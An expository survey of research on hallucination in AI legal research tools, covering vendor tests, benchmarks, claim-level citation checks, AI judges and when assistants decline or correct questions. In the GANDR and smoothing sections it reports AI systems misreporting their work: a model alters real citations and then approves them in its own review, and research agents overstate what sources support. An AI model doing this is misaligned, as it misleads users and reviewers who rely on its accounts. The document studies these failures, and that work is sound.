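Companies that sell legal research have large, well-maintained collections, so their products are a good test of what retrieval achieves. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without search. They registered their 202 questions in advance so that they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 had a false premise.

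The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or left key statements without a citation, and as accurate if it was correct and properly cited. A second grader, who had not seen the first grades, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the first grade on 85.4% of them.

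Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in slightly more than one in six answers, and Westlaw's tool in one in three. Lexis+ AI was accurate 65% of the time, Westlaw's tool 41% and Practical Law 19%. Practical Law gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, which kept its hallucination rate down, but close to half of its complete answers were hallucinated. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the journal version of the study, reports the same pattern. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 overall, but the two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's tool and Practical Law, were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4 when they answered.

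These rates are measured per answer, so a longer answer has more chances to contain a mistake. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

Some of the errors began with retrieval. When asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case with a plaintiff named Luther. Other errors came from the model. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. It also repeated statements from overruled cases without citing them. The researchers suspect that the system suppressed citations to overruled cases after the model had already drawn on those cases, which would hide the source where a reader most needs to check it.

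#### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study tested Lexis+ AI and only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of how-to guides. It did not test Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for questions about primary law. According to LawSites' *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024), the company had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. It then granted access, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three products.

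LexisNexis told LawSites that its own analysis found a much lower rate and that it had upgraded the product since the test. It also defended its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that every link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could keep this promise by citing the same famous case in every answer. Their definition of hallucination is more useful for compliance work, because an answer can link to a real document and still state an invented duty.

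Thomson Reuters reported about 90% accuracy for the Westlaw tool in its own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions and two lawyers to grade each answer. It suggested that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely ask, but that can explain only part of the gap between its figure and the study's 41%. The two least typical groups, false premises and simple facts, made up 52 of the 202 questions. Even if the tool had failed all 52, its accuracy on the other 150 would have been only about 55%. The company may also have counted correct answers without citations as accurate, which the study did not. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes a legal technology blog's complaint that the vendors have never published the internal data behind their objections.

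#### Tests of newer products

The original rates are now more than two years old, yet *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites them for commercial tools. According to LLRX, the study covered neither Westlaw's CoCounsel nor Lexis's Protégé, both released in 2025. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The case shows that errors still occur, but it doesn't show how often.

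Afane and colleagues come closest to a retest. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. The answer key came from a survey that takes federal lawyers more than six months to compile. In the table, precision is the share of a system's "yes" answers that matched the key, and recall is the share of the key's "yes" answers that the system also gave.

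| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best plain RAG from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool found most of the relevant laws but answered "yes" far too often. For example, it treated laws about deducting child support from benefits as authority to deduct food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI missed about seven in ten of the relevant laws. When it was asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

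The comparison favours STARA in some ways. Several of the researchers had helped to develop it, and they had to shorten the background to each question to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit. They also checked STARA's apparent errors much more thoroughly than the commercial tools'. Of STARA's 181 unexpected "yes" answers, 135 were correct and identified provisions that the government's lawyers had missed. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. A smaller check suggests that the commercial tools would have gained less, since only 5 of 47 unexpected answers from Westlaw and 3 of 8 from Lexis were correct.

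STARA also missed some rules because it searched only statutes. Utah, Oregon and Nevada put their rules on looking for part-time work in regulations or policy documents.

*VLAIR* (2025), from the testing company Vals AI, gives a more favourable picture. It tested three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions from law firms. The specialist products scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. All four beat a group of lawyers working without generative AI on the overall score, which also covered sources and style. But scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction. The market leaders were absent, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes. Vals AI tests only products whose makers agree and lets them withdraw before publication, so weak products can easily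 be missing from the results.

### Long contexts and repeated searches

A developer can avoid ranking by giving the model the whole law. This is the simplest solution for the stolen laptop, because the Breach Notification Rule has only a handful of sections. The model would still need a search for state law.

Larger collections are less suitable. Ju and Lee's 718 articles come to about 478,000 tokens, and a national code is far longer. *CRAwLeR* (2026) notes that long-context models could in principle pick out the relevant passages themselves if the collection fits, but they would have to process a great deal of irrelevant text. At Ontario Power Generation, longer contexts improved recall up to a point. After that, de Costa and colleagues encountered what they call "context rot", in which the key facts are present but the model has more and more trouble using them. This is one company's experience,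 and newer models may cope better, so long contexts are worth testing on the collection in question.

Another option is to let the model search repeatedly. In the company's second design, the model sends a query, reads about five passages, and rewrites the query or narrows it to a particular document. When the passages point to one document, it can have a cheaper model read the whole of it. The rule is to do this only if

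expected gain in evidence > λ₁ × added time + λ₂ × added cost,

where the two λ values express how much the company minds waiting and paying. The third design writes a research plan first and assigns parts of it to subordinate agents, each of which returns only a summary. This keeps the main model's context short, but a summary can drop an exception. Complex tasks typically take 10 to 20 minutes, and some take up to an hour.

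Repeated search should suit delegated rules, since a model that reads "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" can then look up the decree, but it must first recognise that it needs to. *LRAS* (2026) examined 705 legal questions that a model with a search tool had answered wrongly. The model had searched for only 202 of them (28.7%), and searching corrected the answer in 58 of those cases. A system for regulatory questions should therefore require a search instead of leaving the decision to the model.

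The quality of the collection also matters. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) trained a small model to search a local index of statutes. When asked to reproduce the text of a legal article, it scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the true wording. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63.3, and general research agents that search the web scored below 55. Training on legal tasks gave the small model an advantage, but the size of the gap suggests that an agent should quote from a stored copy of the law.

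STARA applies a language model to every provision that passes its keyword filter, instead of keeping only the ten best matches. This takes about 3.3 hours for one question across all fifty states, or 50 minutes if four tasks run at once. A clinic manager dealing with a stolen laptop won't wait that long, but a hospital chain compiling breach deadlines for every state where it operates probably can.

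## Tying each claim to a provision and checking it

After a system retrieves the governing provisions, the model still has to write an answer that someone can check against them. Many systems let the model write freely and list its sources at the end. If an answer about a stolen laptop contains eight claims and ends with three section numbers, the reader has to work out which section supports which claim, and can easily overlook a claim that has no support.

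### Claims listed under provisions

RefWalk, the system that Ju and Lee built to follow cross-references, reverses the usual order of writing. The model fills in a form. It gives the identifier of a retrieved provision, lists the claims it takes from that provision, and writes the final answer last. For a clinic that asks whether HIPAA requires it to encrypt stored patient records, the completed form might look like this:

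A clinic does not have to encrypt stored ePHI in every case. Encryption is an addressable specification under 45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(iv), so 45 CFR 164.306(d)(3) requires the clinic to assess whether it is reasonable and appropriate. If the clinic finds that it is, it must encrypt. Otherwise, it must document why not and adopt an equivalent alternative where one is reasonable and appropriate.

(The real form is in JSON, a data format that software can read, and its headings are the collection's own passage identifiers.)

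The form makes an answer easier to check, because software can compare each heading with the list of retrieved passages and a reader can take the claims one at a time. The claims can still be false. For example, a model can list a duty to do a yearly risk analysis under 45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(A), which sets no interval. The final answer is also free text, so it can include a duty missing from the list above it. A developer could prevent this by having software assemble the answer from the listed claims, though the result would probably read badly.

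To measure the effect of the form, Ju and Lee kept RefWalk's retrieval but replaced the form with an ordinary prompt that asks for an unstructured answer with the citations on the last line. They tested two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters (numerical weights), on 100 questions about HIPAA and 231 about the Korean research-funding rules.

| Questions and model | Citation F1 with the form | Citation F1 without | Claim F1 with the form | Claim F1 without |
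|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, 4B | 84.0 | 70.6 | 72.4 | 58.3 |
| HIPAA, 35B | 85.3 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 66.4 |
| Korean rules, 4B | 47.0 | 40.2 | 36.4 | 34.7 |
| Korean rules, 35B | 54.9 | 51.8 | 41.1 | 37.9 |

Part of the HIPAA gain probably comes from the wording of the prompt. The HIPAA prompt with the form also includes an instruction to "cite minimally", with one rule per question as the default, which the ordinary prompt lacks. Many of the HIPAA questions probably need only one rule, so the instruction alone would raise the score. It would do harm on a question like the stolen laptop, which needs five sections. The Korean prompt lacks this instruction, so the smaller Korean gains of 6.8 and 3.1 points are a better guide to the form's effect. But the Korean comparison doesn't fully isolate that effect, because the prompt with the form also restates the question's topic and conditions and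 includes an instruction to look for exceptions.

The form raises precision but lowers recall. On the Korean rules, it raised the larger model's citation precision from 57.0% to 68.0% and lowered its recall from 56.3% to 53.6%. In Ju and Lee's test with irrelevant provisions mixed in, precision was also higher with the form than with plain RAG, at 85.2% against 82.3%, but F1 was lower, at 67.4 against 70.3. When the model received only the correct provisions, the gap in F1 was wider, at 76.0 against 82.9. The model was leaving out provisions it had been given. An easy remedy, which none of these studies tested, is to print the retrieved but uncited provisions below the answer so that the reader can check them for a missing duty.

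All these scores give credit for citing the right article, even if the paragraph is wrong. When Ju and Lee required the exact paragraph, RefWalk's citation F1 on the Korean rules fell from 54.9 to 38.1. The paragraph matters in HIPAA too, because section 164.312(a)(2) requires a procedure for reaching data in an emergency but lists encryption as addressable.

### The checks in order of cost

A developer can check the claims in a finished answer in at least four ways. Some of these checks need only a text comparison, so it makes sense to run them first and on every claim.

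| Check | Method | Error it can catch | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited provision exist, and did the system retrieve it? | Software looks up the identifier | A citation of 45 CFR 164.313 | A real provision that does not contain the duty |
| Does the quotation match? | Software compares the words | An altered or invented quotation | An accurate quotation that leaves out a condition |
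| Does the passage support the claim? | A model compares the two | A yearly risk analysis attributed to section 164.308 | An exception in another section |
| Do repeated answers agree? | Models answer many times | A deadline that a model invents in one run only | A mistake that every run repeats |

#### Existence and quotation

Checking that a provision exists catches invented provisions but misses real ones that do not support the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark published in October 2026, examined 5,140 legal citations from 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% cited a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% cited a provision that does not exist. An existence check would therefore have caught only about 3 in every 100 faulty citations. The weakest models produced a disproportionate share of the invented provisions, so the check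 will matter less as models improve.

It is more useful for answers that cite the open web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the systems tested fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited.

Requiring that the system retrieved the provision it cites is a stricter test and adds almost no work. It also catches real section numbers that the model supplied from memory. Some of those will be right, but the later checks need the provision's text, so the system should fetch it before accepting the citation.

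A quotation check searches the stored text for the quoted words. It should ignore differences in spacing and punctuation, or it will reject accurate quotations. Its main weakness is that it accepts selective quotations. HIPAA's encryption specification reads "Implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt electronic protected health information", under a heading that includes the word "Addressable". An answer that quotes the sentence without the heading passes the check and appears to prove that encryption is mandatory.

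Paraphrased claims contain no quotation to match, but software can still compare their names, dates and numbers with the retrieved text. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, score each such detail for shared wording, similar meaning and matching numbers. The number score is

numbers in both texts ÷ numbers in either text.

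If the passage contains the numbers 60 and 500, a claim about "72 hours" scores 0 and a claim about "60 days" scores 1/2, because it matches only one of the two numbers. Because a detail can match by accident, Jia and colleagues repeat the comparison after removing the best-matching piece of evidence and after stripping out formatting, and they treat a large drop in the score as a warning. On LLaMA2-13B, an older model, the method ranked a hallucinated answer as riskier than a sound one about 88% of the time.

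A claim can give the same number as the provision but apply it to the wrong event. For example, it might count the 60 days for reporting a small breach to HHS from discovery instead of from the end of the calendar year.

#### Whether the passage supports the claim

A cited page can exist and be on topic without supporting the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often this happens outside law. They gave 14 models general research questions, extracted each cited claim from the resulting reports, fetched the cited page and had an AI judge compare the two. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

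The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the software attached each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including some the model may not have meant it to cover, and the judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported. These choices are less likely to explain why support fell as the models searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the sources stayed on topic. Repeated searching may be the best way to find a delegated rule, but a model's claims need more checking as it collects more passages.

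A person or, at scale, another model therefore has to compare the claim with the passage. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five such support checkers on 208 scientific claims that people had already labelled. The table applies the results to an answer with 20 claims, 16 sound and 4 weak.

| Support checker | Weak claims flagged, of 4 | Sound claims flagged, of 16 |
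|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| RAGAS | 3.8 | 11.2 |
| DeBERTa | 3.9 | 12.0 |

DeBERTa catches almost every weak claim, but it flags nearly everything, and a reviewer who gets 16 warnings about 20 claims may as well read the whole answer. AttrScore-3B spares the reviewer most of that work but misses almost half of the weak claims. The checkers differ mainly in how readily they flag a claim. When Goo and colleagues adjusted three of them to catch the same share of unsupported claims, all three raised similar numbers of false alarms, and the small AttrScore model did about as well as GPT-4o.

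The error rate a developer can report also depends on the checker. On one set of outputs from research agents, the five checkers' estimates of the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, and the checkers often disagreed about which citations to flag. An error rate of 3% therefore means little unless the developer names the checker. The results in the table above are also a poor guide to how the checkers perform on other kinds of text. Four of them rejected at least half of the sound claims in the labelled test, yet none flagged more than about 18% of the citations in the agents' outputs.

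Goo and colleagues suggest a way to choose the line deliberately. A developer collects n claims that people have judged unsupported, runs the checker on them, and sorts its support scores from lowest to highest. To let no more than a share α of unsupported claims through, the developer flags every new claim that scores no higher than the one in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 unsupported claims and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the 90th-lowest score is the threshold. The rule flags an unsupported claim with at least 90% probability. With fewer than nine examples, k is larger than n, and the developer would have to flag every claim.

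This guarantee holds only if new errors resemble the labelled ones, and that condition is easy to break. If the developer calibrates the checker on invented duties, which are easy to spot, it will catch fewer than 90% of the claims that merely omit an exception. A developer of a HIPAA assistant therefore needs labelled errors from HIPAA answers, including subtle ones. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms.

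A yes-or-no verdict doesn't suit claims that go slightly too far. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". A smoothed claim has some support in its sources but is stronger or broader than they justify, as when a rule that lists encryption as "addressable" is reported as "HIPAA requires encryption". For each claim, they searched the cited documents twice, once for supporting evidence and once for anything that limits or contradicts the claim. An AI judge then scored how far the claim went beyond the evidence. In every combination of seven systems and four sets of research questions, at least 22% of the main conclusions were materially overstated. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85–93%.

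These were conclusions from open-ended research reports, which leave more room for overstatement than a question about a deadline. The second search would still be useful in regulatory work. If a checker only tests whether section 164.404 supports a claim, nothing directs it to the police exception in section 164.412. It could find that exception if it also looked for anything that limits the claim, provided it can search the whole rule and not just the cited passage.

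### GANDR's drafter and critic

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, put a citation check and a support check into one legal question-answering system. It works in three steps:

1. A Drafter receives the question and eight retrieved passages. It writes a conclusion, the rule, an explanation, an application to the facts, and the conclusion again, with a citation after each claim in the explanation and application.
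2. A Critic, which is the same model in a separate session, receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning. It splits the draft into claims and marks each one as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited.
3. Software checks that the five parts are present and in order. If they are, the system releases the draft with the Critic's audit attached. If not, the Drafter tries again with the Critic's comments, for up to three rounds.

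Qian and colleagues compared GANDR with five other set-ups on 185 legal questions, using the same model throughout. Their strict score counts an answer as correct only if it reaches the right conclusion, contains at least one citation, and cites nothing outside the eight retrieved passages. The last column of the table gives scores without penalties for unusual brackets and similar formatting slips in citations.

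| Set-up | Right conclusion | Strict score | Strict score, ignoring form |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 57.3% | 38.4% | 56.2% |
| One structured prompt with a self-check | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| One prompt with better retrieval | 60.5% | 43.2% | 60.0% |
| CrewAI, two agents | 58.4% | 21.6% | 34.6% |
| LangGraph, four steps | 51.4% | 21.6% | 38.4% |
| GANDR | 71.9% | 70.8% | 71.9% |

For the plain prompt and the one with better retrieval, formatting caused nearly all of the loss between the first two columns. The two multi-step set-ups had a more serious problem. In CrewAI, one agent made up labels for legal doctrines and passed them to a second agent, which cited them as sources. In LangGraph, the model altered real identifiers, then approved them in a review step that ran in the same session. Both set-ups ran with default settings, so a careful developer might get better results,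 but adding agents doesn't by itself make citations reliable.

GANDR's lead of 11.3 points over the best single prompt is not evidence that the Critic improves accuracy, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. The draft passed the software check in the first round in 98.6% of runs, and no run reached a passing answer through rewriting, so the audit did not raise accuracy. GANDR almost always released the Drafter's first attempt. The best single prompt was the Drafter's prompt plus six lines telling the model to check its answer before sending it. Much of the lead may therefore come from leaving out those six lines, though the researchers did not test this separately. The lead also shrank to between 3.2 and 6.5 points with three other models.

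Giving the audit more power made the results worse. In a variant that released a draft only if the audit verified 95% of its claims, the system rewrote almost every answer, and the strict score fell to 48.1%.

#### What the audit is worth to a reader

The audit can still help someone decide which claims to check. Two law-trained annotators reviewed 148 claims without seeing the Critic's verdicts. On the 131 claims where they agreed, the audit flagged weak claims with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.88. If these rates held for an answer with 20 claims, 4 of them weak, the audit would catch about 3.5 of the weak claims and raise about 0.9 false alarms. The reader would check four or five claims instead of 20 and find most of the weak ones.

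That is probably too optimistic. Qian and colleagues sampled equal numbers of claims for each of the four verdicts, so the audit had flagged three-quarters of the sample. The published rates imply that 88 of the 131 claims were weak, a far higher share than 4 in 20, and that the audit flagged 19 of the 43 sound claims. At that rate, 16 sound claims would produce about 7 false alarms instead of 0.9, although the sampling inflates the 7.

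The annotators judged 11 of the 35 claims that the audit passed, nearly a third, to be weak. A flag is therefore a good reason to look at a claim, but claims that pass still need checking. The audit's choice among the four labels is even less reliable, since it matched the annotators' choice for only 46% of the claims.

Claims that a regulation lacks a requirement are hard to check. "HIPAA sets no interval for risk analyses" is correct, but no passage states it, so a support checker may well flag it. Such claims are often the most useful part of a regulatory answer, but Qian and colleagues list them as an unsolved case. One workaround is to cite the provision where an interval would appear and name the sections the system searched.

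The audit is affordable. At May 2026 prices, running GANDR with GPT-5.4 on the 185 questions cost about $10.30, or between 5 and 6 cents per question, compared with less than 2 cents per question for the single prompt.

### How far to trust an AI judge

Many of the scores above depend on an AI judge, so they can reflect the judge's mistakes as well as the quality of the answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering from statutes, compared an AI judge's grades with those of human raters and found that they agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In another 10.8% of cases, the judge rejected an answer that the raters considered correct, often because it was accurate but not specific enough. The judge accepted an answer that the raters considered wrong in only 0.9% of cases. Overall, the judge marked 62.1% of the answers correct, compared with 72.0% for the raters.

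The judge in the Colombian benchmark made the opposite mistake. It agreed with a three-person legal team in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. It raised no false alarms, so in the other 9% it must have missed a bad citation. The benchmark's count of faulty citations may therefore be too low.

A judge with an agreement rate of around 90% can thus still make the reported error rate too high or too low. A developer should have people grade a sample of the judge's verdicts, count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims separately, and use those counts to correct the reported error rate. These judges also had information that isn't available in live use. Each question in *Beyond Case Law* came with an official answer, but a model checking the answer to a clinic manager's new question has only the retrieved passages.

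### Agreement between repeated answers

The most compute-intensive of the four checks is to have models answer the question many times and see whether the answers agree. It assumes that invented details vary between attempts while facts stay the same. In the simplest version, a model answers twice and declines if the answers differ. This reduced errors in tests by Kalai and colleagues.

Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, describe a larger version that Meta uses to turn legal texts into specifications for its engineers. Four models each write four drafts, with a different amount of randomness in each. Software scores every pair of drafts:

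agreement = 0.65 × similarity of meaning + 0.35 × shared word order.

The system selects the draft with the highest average agreement. If that average is below 0.8, the system flags the question as ambiguous and offers no draft.

In an offline test with eight answers per question from two models, this method classified 54.2% of contract clauses correctly, compared with 35.1% for a single answer. For 30.3% of the clauses, none of the eight answers was right, so choosing among them could not have helped. For another 15.5%, at least one answer was right but the method chose a wrong one.

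Meta's lawyers also compared the system's drafts with drafts by human experts, and preferred the system's in 30 of 37 comparisons. This overstates the system's advantage, because the reviewers saw short extracts. The human drafters had defined each term once for a whole document, so their extracts looked incomplete. The system also did worse on the measure that matters most here, references without a source, which reviewers found in 25.2% of its drafts and 12.4% of the human ones. In the system's drafts, these were often numbers that the model had calculated from the text.

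Agreement between answers is weak evidence if they share a cause of error. Fang and colleagues consider 16 answers, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and define failure as at least 70% being wrong. The risk of failure is about 1 in 100 million if the errors are independent, but rises to about 1 in 10,000 if answers from the same model have a correlation of 0.5.

Even the higher figure depends on different models erring independently, and models that learned from the same commentary may not. If all four have learned the false claim that HIPAA requires a yearly risk analysis, all 16 answers can agree and be wrong. In the extreme case, where the answers are always right or wrong together, the risk is 10%, the same as for a single answer. Repeating the question also won't supply a missing provision if every run uses the same retrieved passages.

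The formula can also miss a difference in deadlines. Changing 60 to 30 in the sentence "The clinic must notify each affected patient without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after it discovers the breach" leaves 20 of its 21 words in place. Even if the similarity of meaning were only 0.75, the agreement score would be 0.82, and the two drafts would count as agreeing. For regulatory answers, it would make more sense to extract the section number, the deadline and the event that triggers the deadline from each answer and compare those directly. Fang's team did not test this.

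### Supported claims that are legally wrong

A claim can pass all four checks and still mislead the user. Suppose a thief steals a clinic's laptop, but the clinic had encrypted the data to the standards in HHS guidance, so it may not have to notify anyone. The assistant still answers, "You must notify each affected patient within 60 days (45 CFR 164.404)." The provision exists, the system retrieved it, it contains the duty and the deadline, and ten more attempts might well produce the same answer.

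*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 Chinese legal research tasks to score whether each authority cited in a report exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it applies to the point at hand. The benchmark multiplies the three scores, so a citation that fails on any one of them gets zero. Giving a Qwen model tools to search statutes and cases raised its score for the amount of legal evidence from 0.32 to 0.49 but lowered its score for trustworthy citations from 0.77 to 0.74. Revising reports with feedback on all three criteria improved them more clearly than just removing citations to authorities that did not exist.

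High scores for trustworthy citations can also be misleading. The legal product Farui had the highest trust score, 0.91, but covered less than half of what the tasks asked for. The benchmark gives a perfect trust score of 1.0 to a report with no legal citations. Li and colleagues therefore combine trust with measures of completeness, and a buyer should ask for both.

A support checker usually overlooks the encrypted laptop because it compares a claim with a passage and never considers the user's circumstances. To test whether a provision applies, a checker also needs the question and any facts the user has given. It can then list the provision's conditions and look for a fact that meets each one. For section 164.404, it would ask:

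- Is the organisation a covered entity?
- Does the incident count as a breach under section 164.402?
- Was the information unsecured?
- When did the organisation discover the breach?

If the manager never mentioned encryption, the third question has no answer, and the assistant should either ask her or add the condition "if the data was not encrypted to the standards in HHS guidance" to its reply. No experiment described here measures this procedure on its own, though the revisions in *LegalCiteTrust* come close. The procedure also relies on the record of each provision's legal status, because a checker will confirm a claim about a proposed or repealed provision as readily as one about a provision in force.

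## When the assistant should decline or correct the question

If the clinic manager does not say whether the stolen laptop was encrypted, the assistant has to ask her, because it cannot find that fact by searching the regulations.

| Situation | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The sources do not settle the matter | "Does our state set a breach deadline shorter than 60 days?" (the collection holds only HIPAA) | Decline, and name the missing source |
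| The user has given too few facts | "Someone stole a laptop. Must we tell our patients?" | Ask about encryption |
| The question assumes a rule that does not exist | "Where do we file our yearly risk analysis with HHS?" | Correct the assumption |
| The law is unsettled | "Must we give a patient the AI-written summary of her visit?" | Say so, and give the competing readings |

Only the state-law question calls for abstention, which means declining to answer all or part of a question because the evidence is insufficient. The assistant can answer the filing question completely by saying that HIPAA requires a risk analysis but does not require it to be done yearly or filed.

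The question about the AI-written summary is harder because the Privacy Rule does not mention such summaries. Holland & Hart says a patient's right of access "likely" covers a saved summary. A clinic could argue that a summary nobody saved is only a draft. The assistant should give both readings, attribute the first to the firm, and explain that the answer may depend on what the clinic did with the summary.

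When a question rests on a false premise, correcting it is better than refusing to answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses the example of someone who asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, when she had joined the majority. An assistant that declines to discuss the case without a citation says nothing false, but it leaves the user believing that she dissented.

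Published abstention rates do not always separate refusals from corrections. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) counts both outright refusals and replies that only correct a mistaken premise as abstentions.

### Questions with a false premise

In one question, Das and colleagues asked how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR contains no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did.

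The original benchmark had only 13 false-premise questions, eight on the GDPR and five on Luxembourg's civil code, so a single answer changes a system's error rate by 12.5 percentage points on the GDPR set or 20 on the civil code set. GPT-5 with the BM25 retriever made no errors on the 13, and Das and colleagues call GPT-5 resilient to this kind of question. But when an outside expert wrote 26 new false-premise questions about the GDPR, the same system made errors on eight. The table shows the share of answers with at least one error on the expert's GDPR questions.

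| Retriever and model | False-premise questions | General research questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 34.4% |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| BM25, GPT-5 | 30.8% | 15.6% |
| E5, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 28.1% |
| E5, GPT-4 | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 23.1% | 15.6% |

All six systems did worse on questions with false premises, though some of the gaps amount to one answer or less. On the civil code, four of the six did worse. The rates count any answer with an unsupported claim as an error, even if the answer rejects the premise, so they do not measure how often a system accepted a false premise.

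In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) measured that more directly. She asked three freely available models, without search, about the GDPR and Saudi Arabia's data protection law. Some questions paired a real article with the wrong subject, for example by asking whether Article 20 of the GDPR governs breach notification. The models agreed with the false pairing in 19.2% of 52 responses and rejected it in 63.5%. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that models will most likely build on the mistaken legal premises of people without a lawyer. The models in Alrajeh's test usually did not accept the false premise, but her questions were plainer than a worried layperson's would be.

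Alrajeh also asked trap questions, for which no correct article exists. The prompt always allowed the reply "no such article", which the models gave for 89.3% of the GDPR traps but only 50.0% of the Saudi ones. They did worst on deadlines that appear in the Saudi implementing regulations but not in the law itself, inventing an article in six of nine responses. A US equivalent would be asking which section of the 1996 Act makes encryption addressable, when only the regulation does. The samples are small, partly because usage limits stopped her at 372 of 720 planned responses.

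#### Denying a rule that exists

An assistant can also wrongly "correct" a sound question. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested this with the video game Minecraft, which, like a legal code, changes through dated additions. They gave models wiki pages from before a cut-off date and asked 300 questions about items that came later. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and gives no protection. The armour does exist, and the model should have replied that the pages do not mention it.

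If a clinic manager asks about the new 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, an assistant whose collection of legal texts ends in October 2026 may tell her that she is mistaken. An assistant should therefore deny that a rule exists only when it has searched the complete, current text of the relevant law, and it should give the date of that text. Otherwise, it can only say where it looked and that it did not find the rule there.

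### When the retrieved passages lack the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates failures of retrieval from failures of the model. It calls retrieved passages sufficient if they contain everything needed for a definitive answer. A language model can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so correctly for 93% of 115 test cases.

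When the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They also gave right answers 35–62% of the time, from memory, by inference or by luck. Joren and colleagues conclude that a system should not decline every time the passages are insufficient, because it would lose those correct answers. That makes sense for trivia, but a right answer without a supporting passage is less useful to a compliance officer, who cannot tell it from a wrong one.

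A sufficient passage can also lead to a wrong answer. A passage that gives a repealed deadline counts as sufficient, and one that states a rule may look sufficient even when an exception to the rule is in another section.

Joren and colleagues found that models declined less often when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without them and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 100% to 18.6%. Thakur and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. They tested 27 newer models, some both with and without extended reasoning. On average, the models admitted ignorance on 17.1% of unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages.

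Much of the conflict probably comes from what each team counted. Joren's figures cover all questions, including the many that retrieval made answerable, which a model should decline less often. Thakur's cover only questions that nobody could answer from the passages. Retrieval helped on those questions, but additional retrieval did not. When models could request up to two further rounds of search, the share fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Related passages seem to lead a model to substitute something familiar.

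Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at admitting ignorance. Without retrieval, extended reasoning made 8 of 13 models worse at it, mostly because they began to deny that the item existed. Thakur and colleagues did not warn the models that the game might have newer items, and adding that warning to the prompt might reduce the denials.

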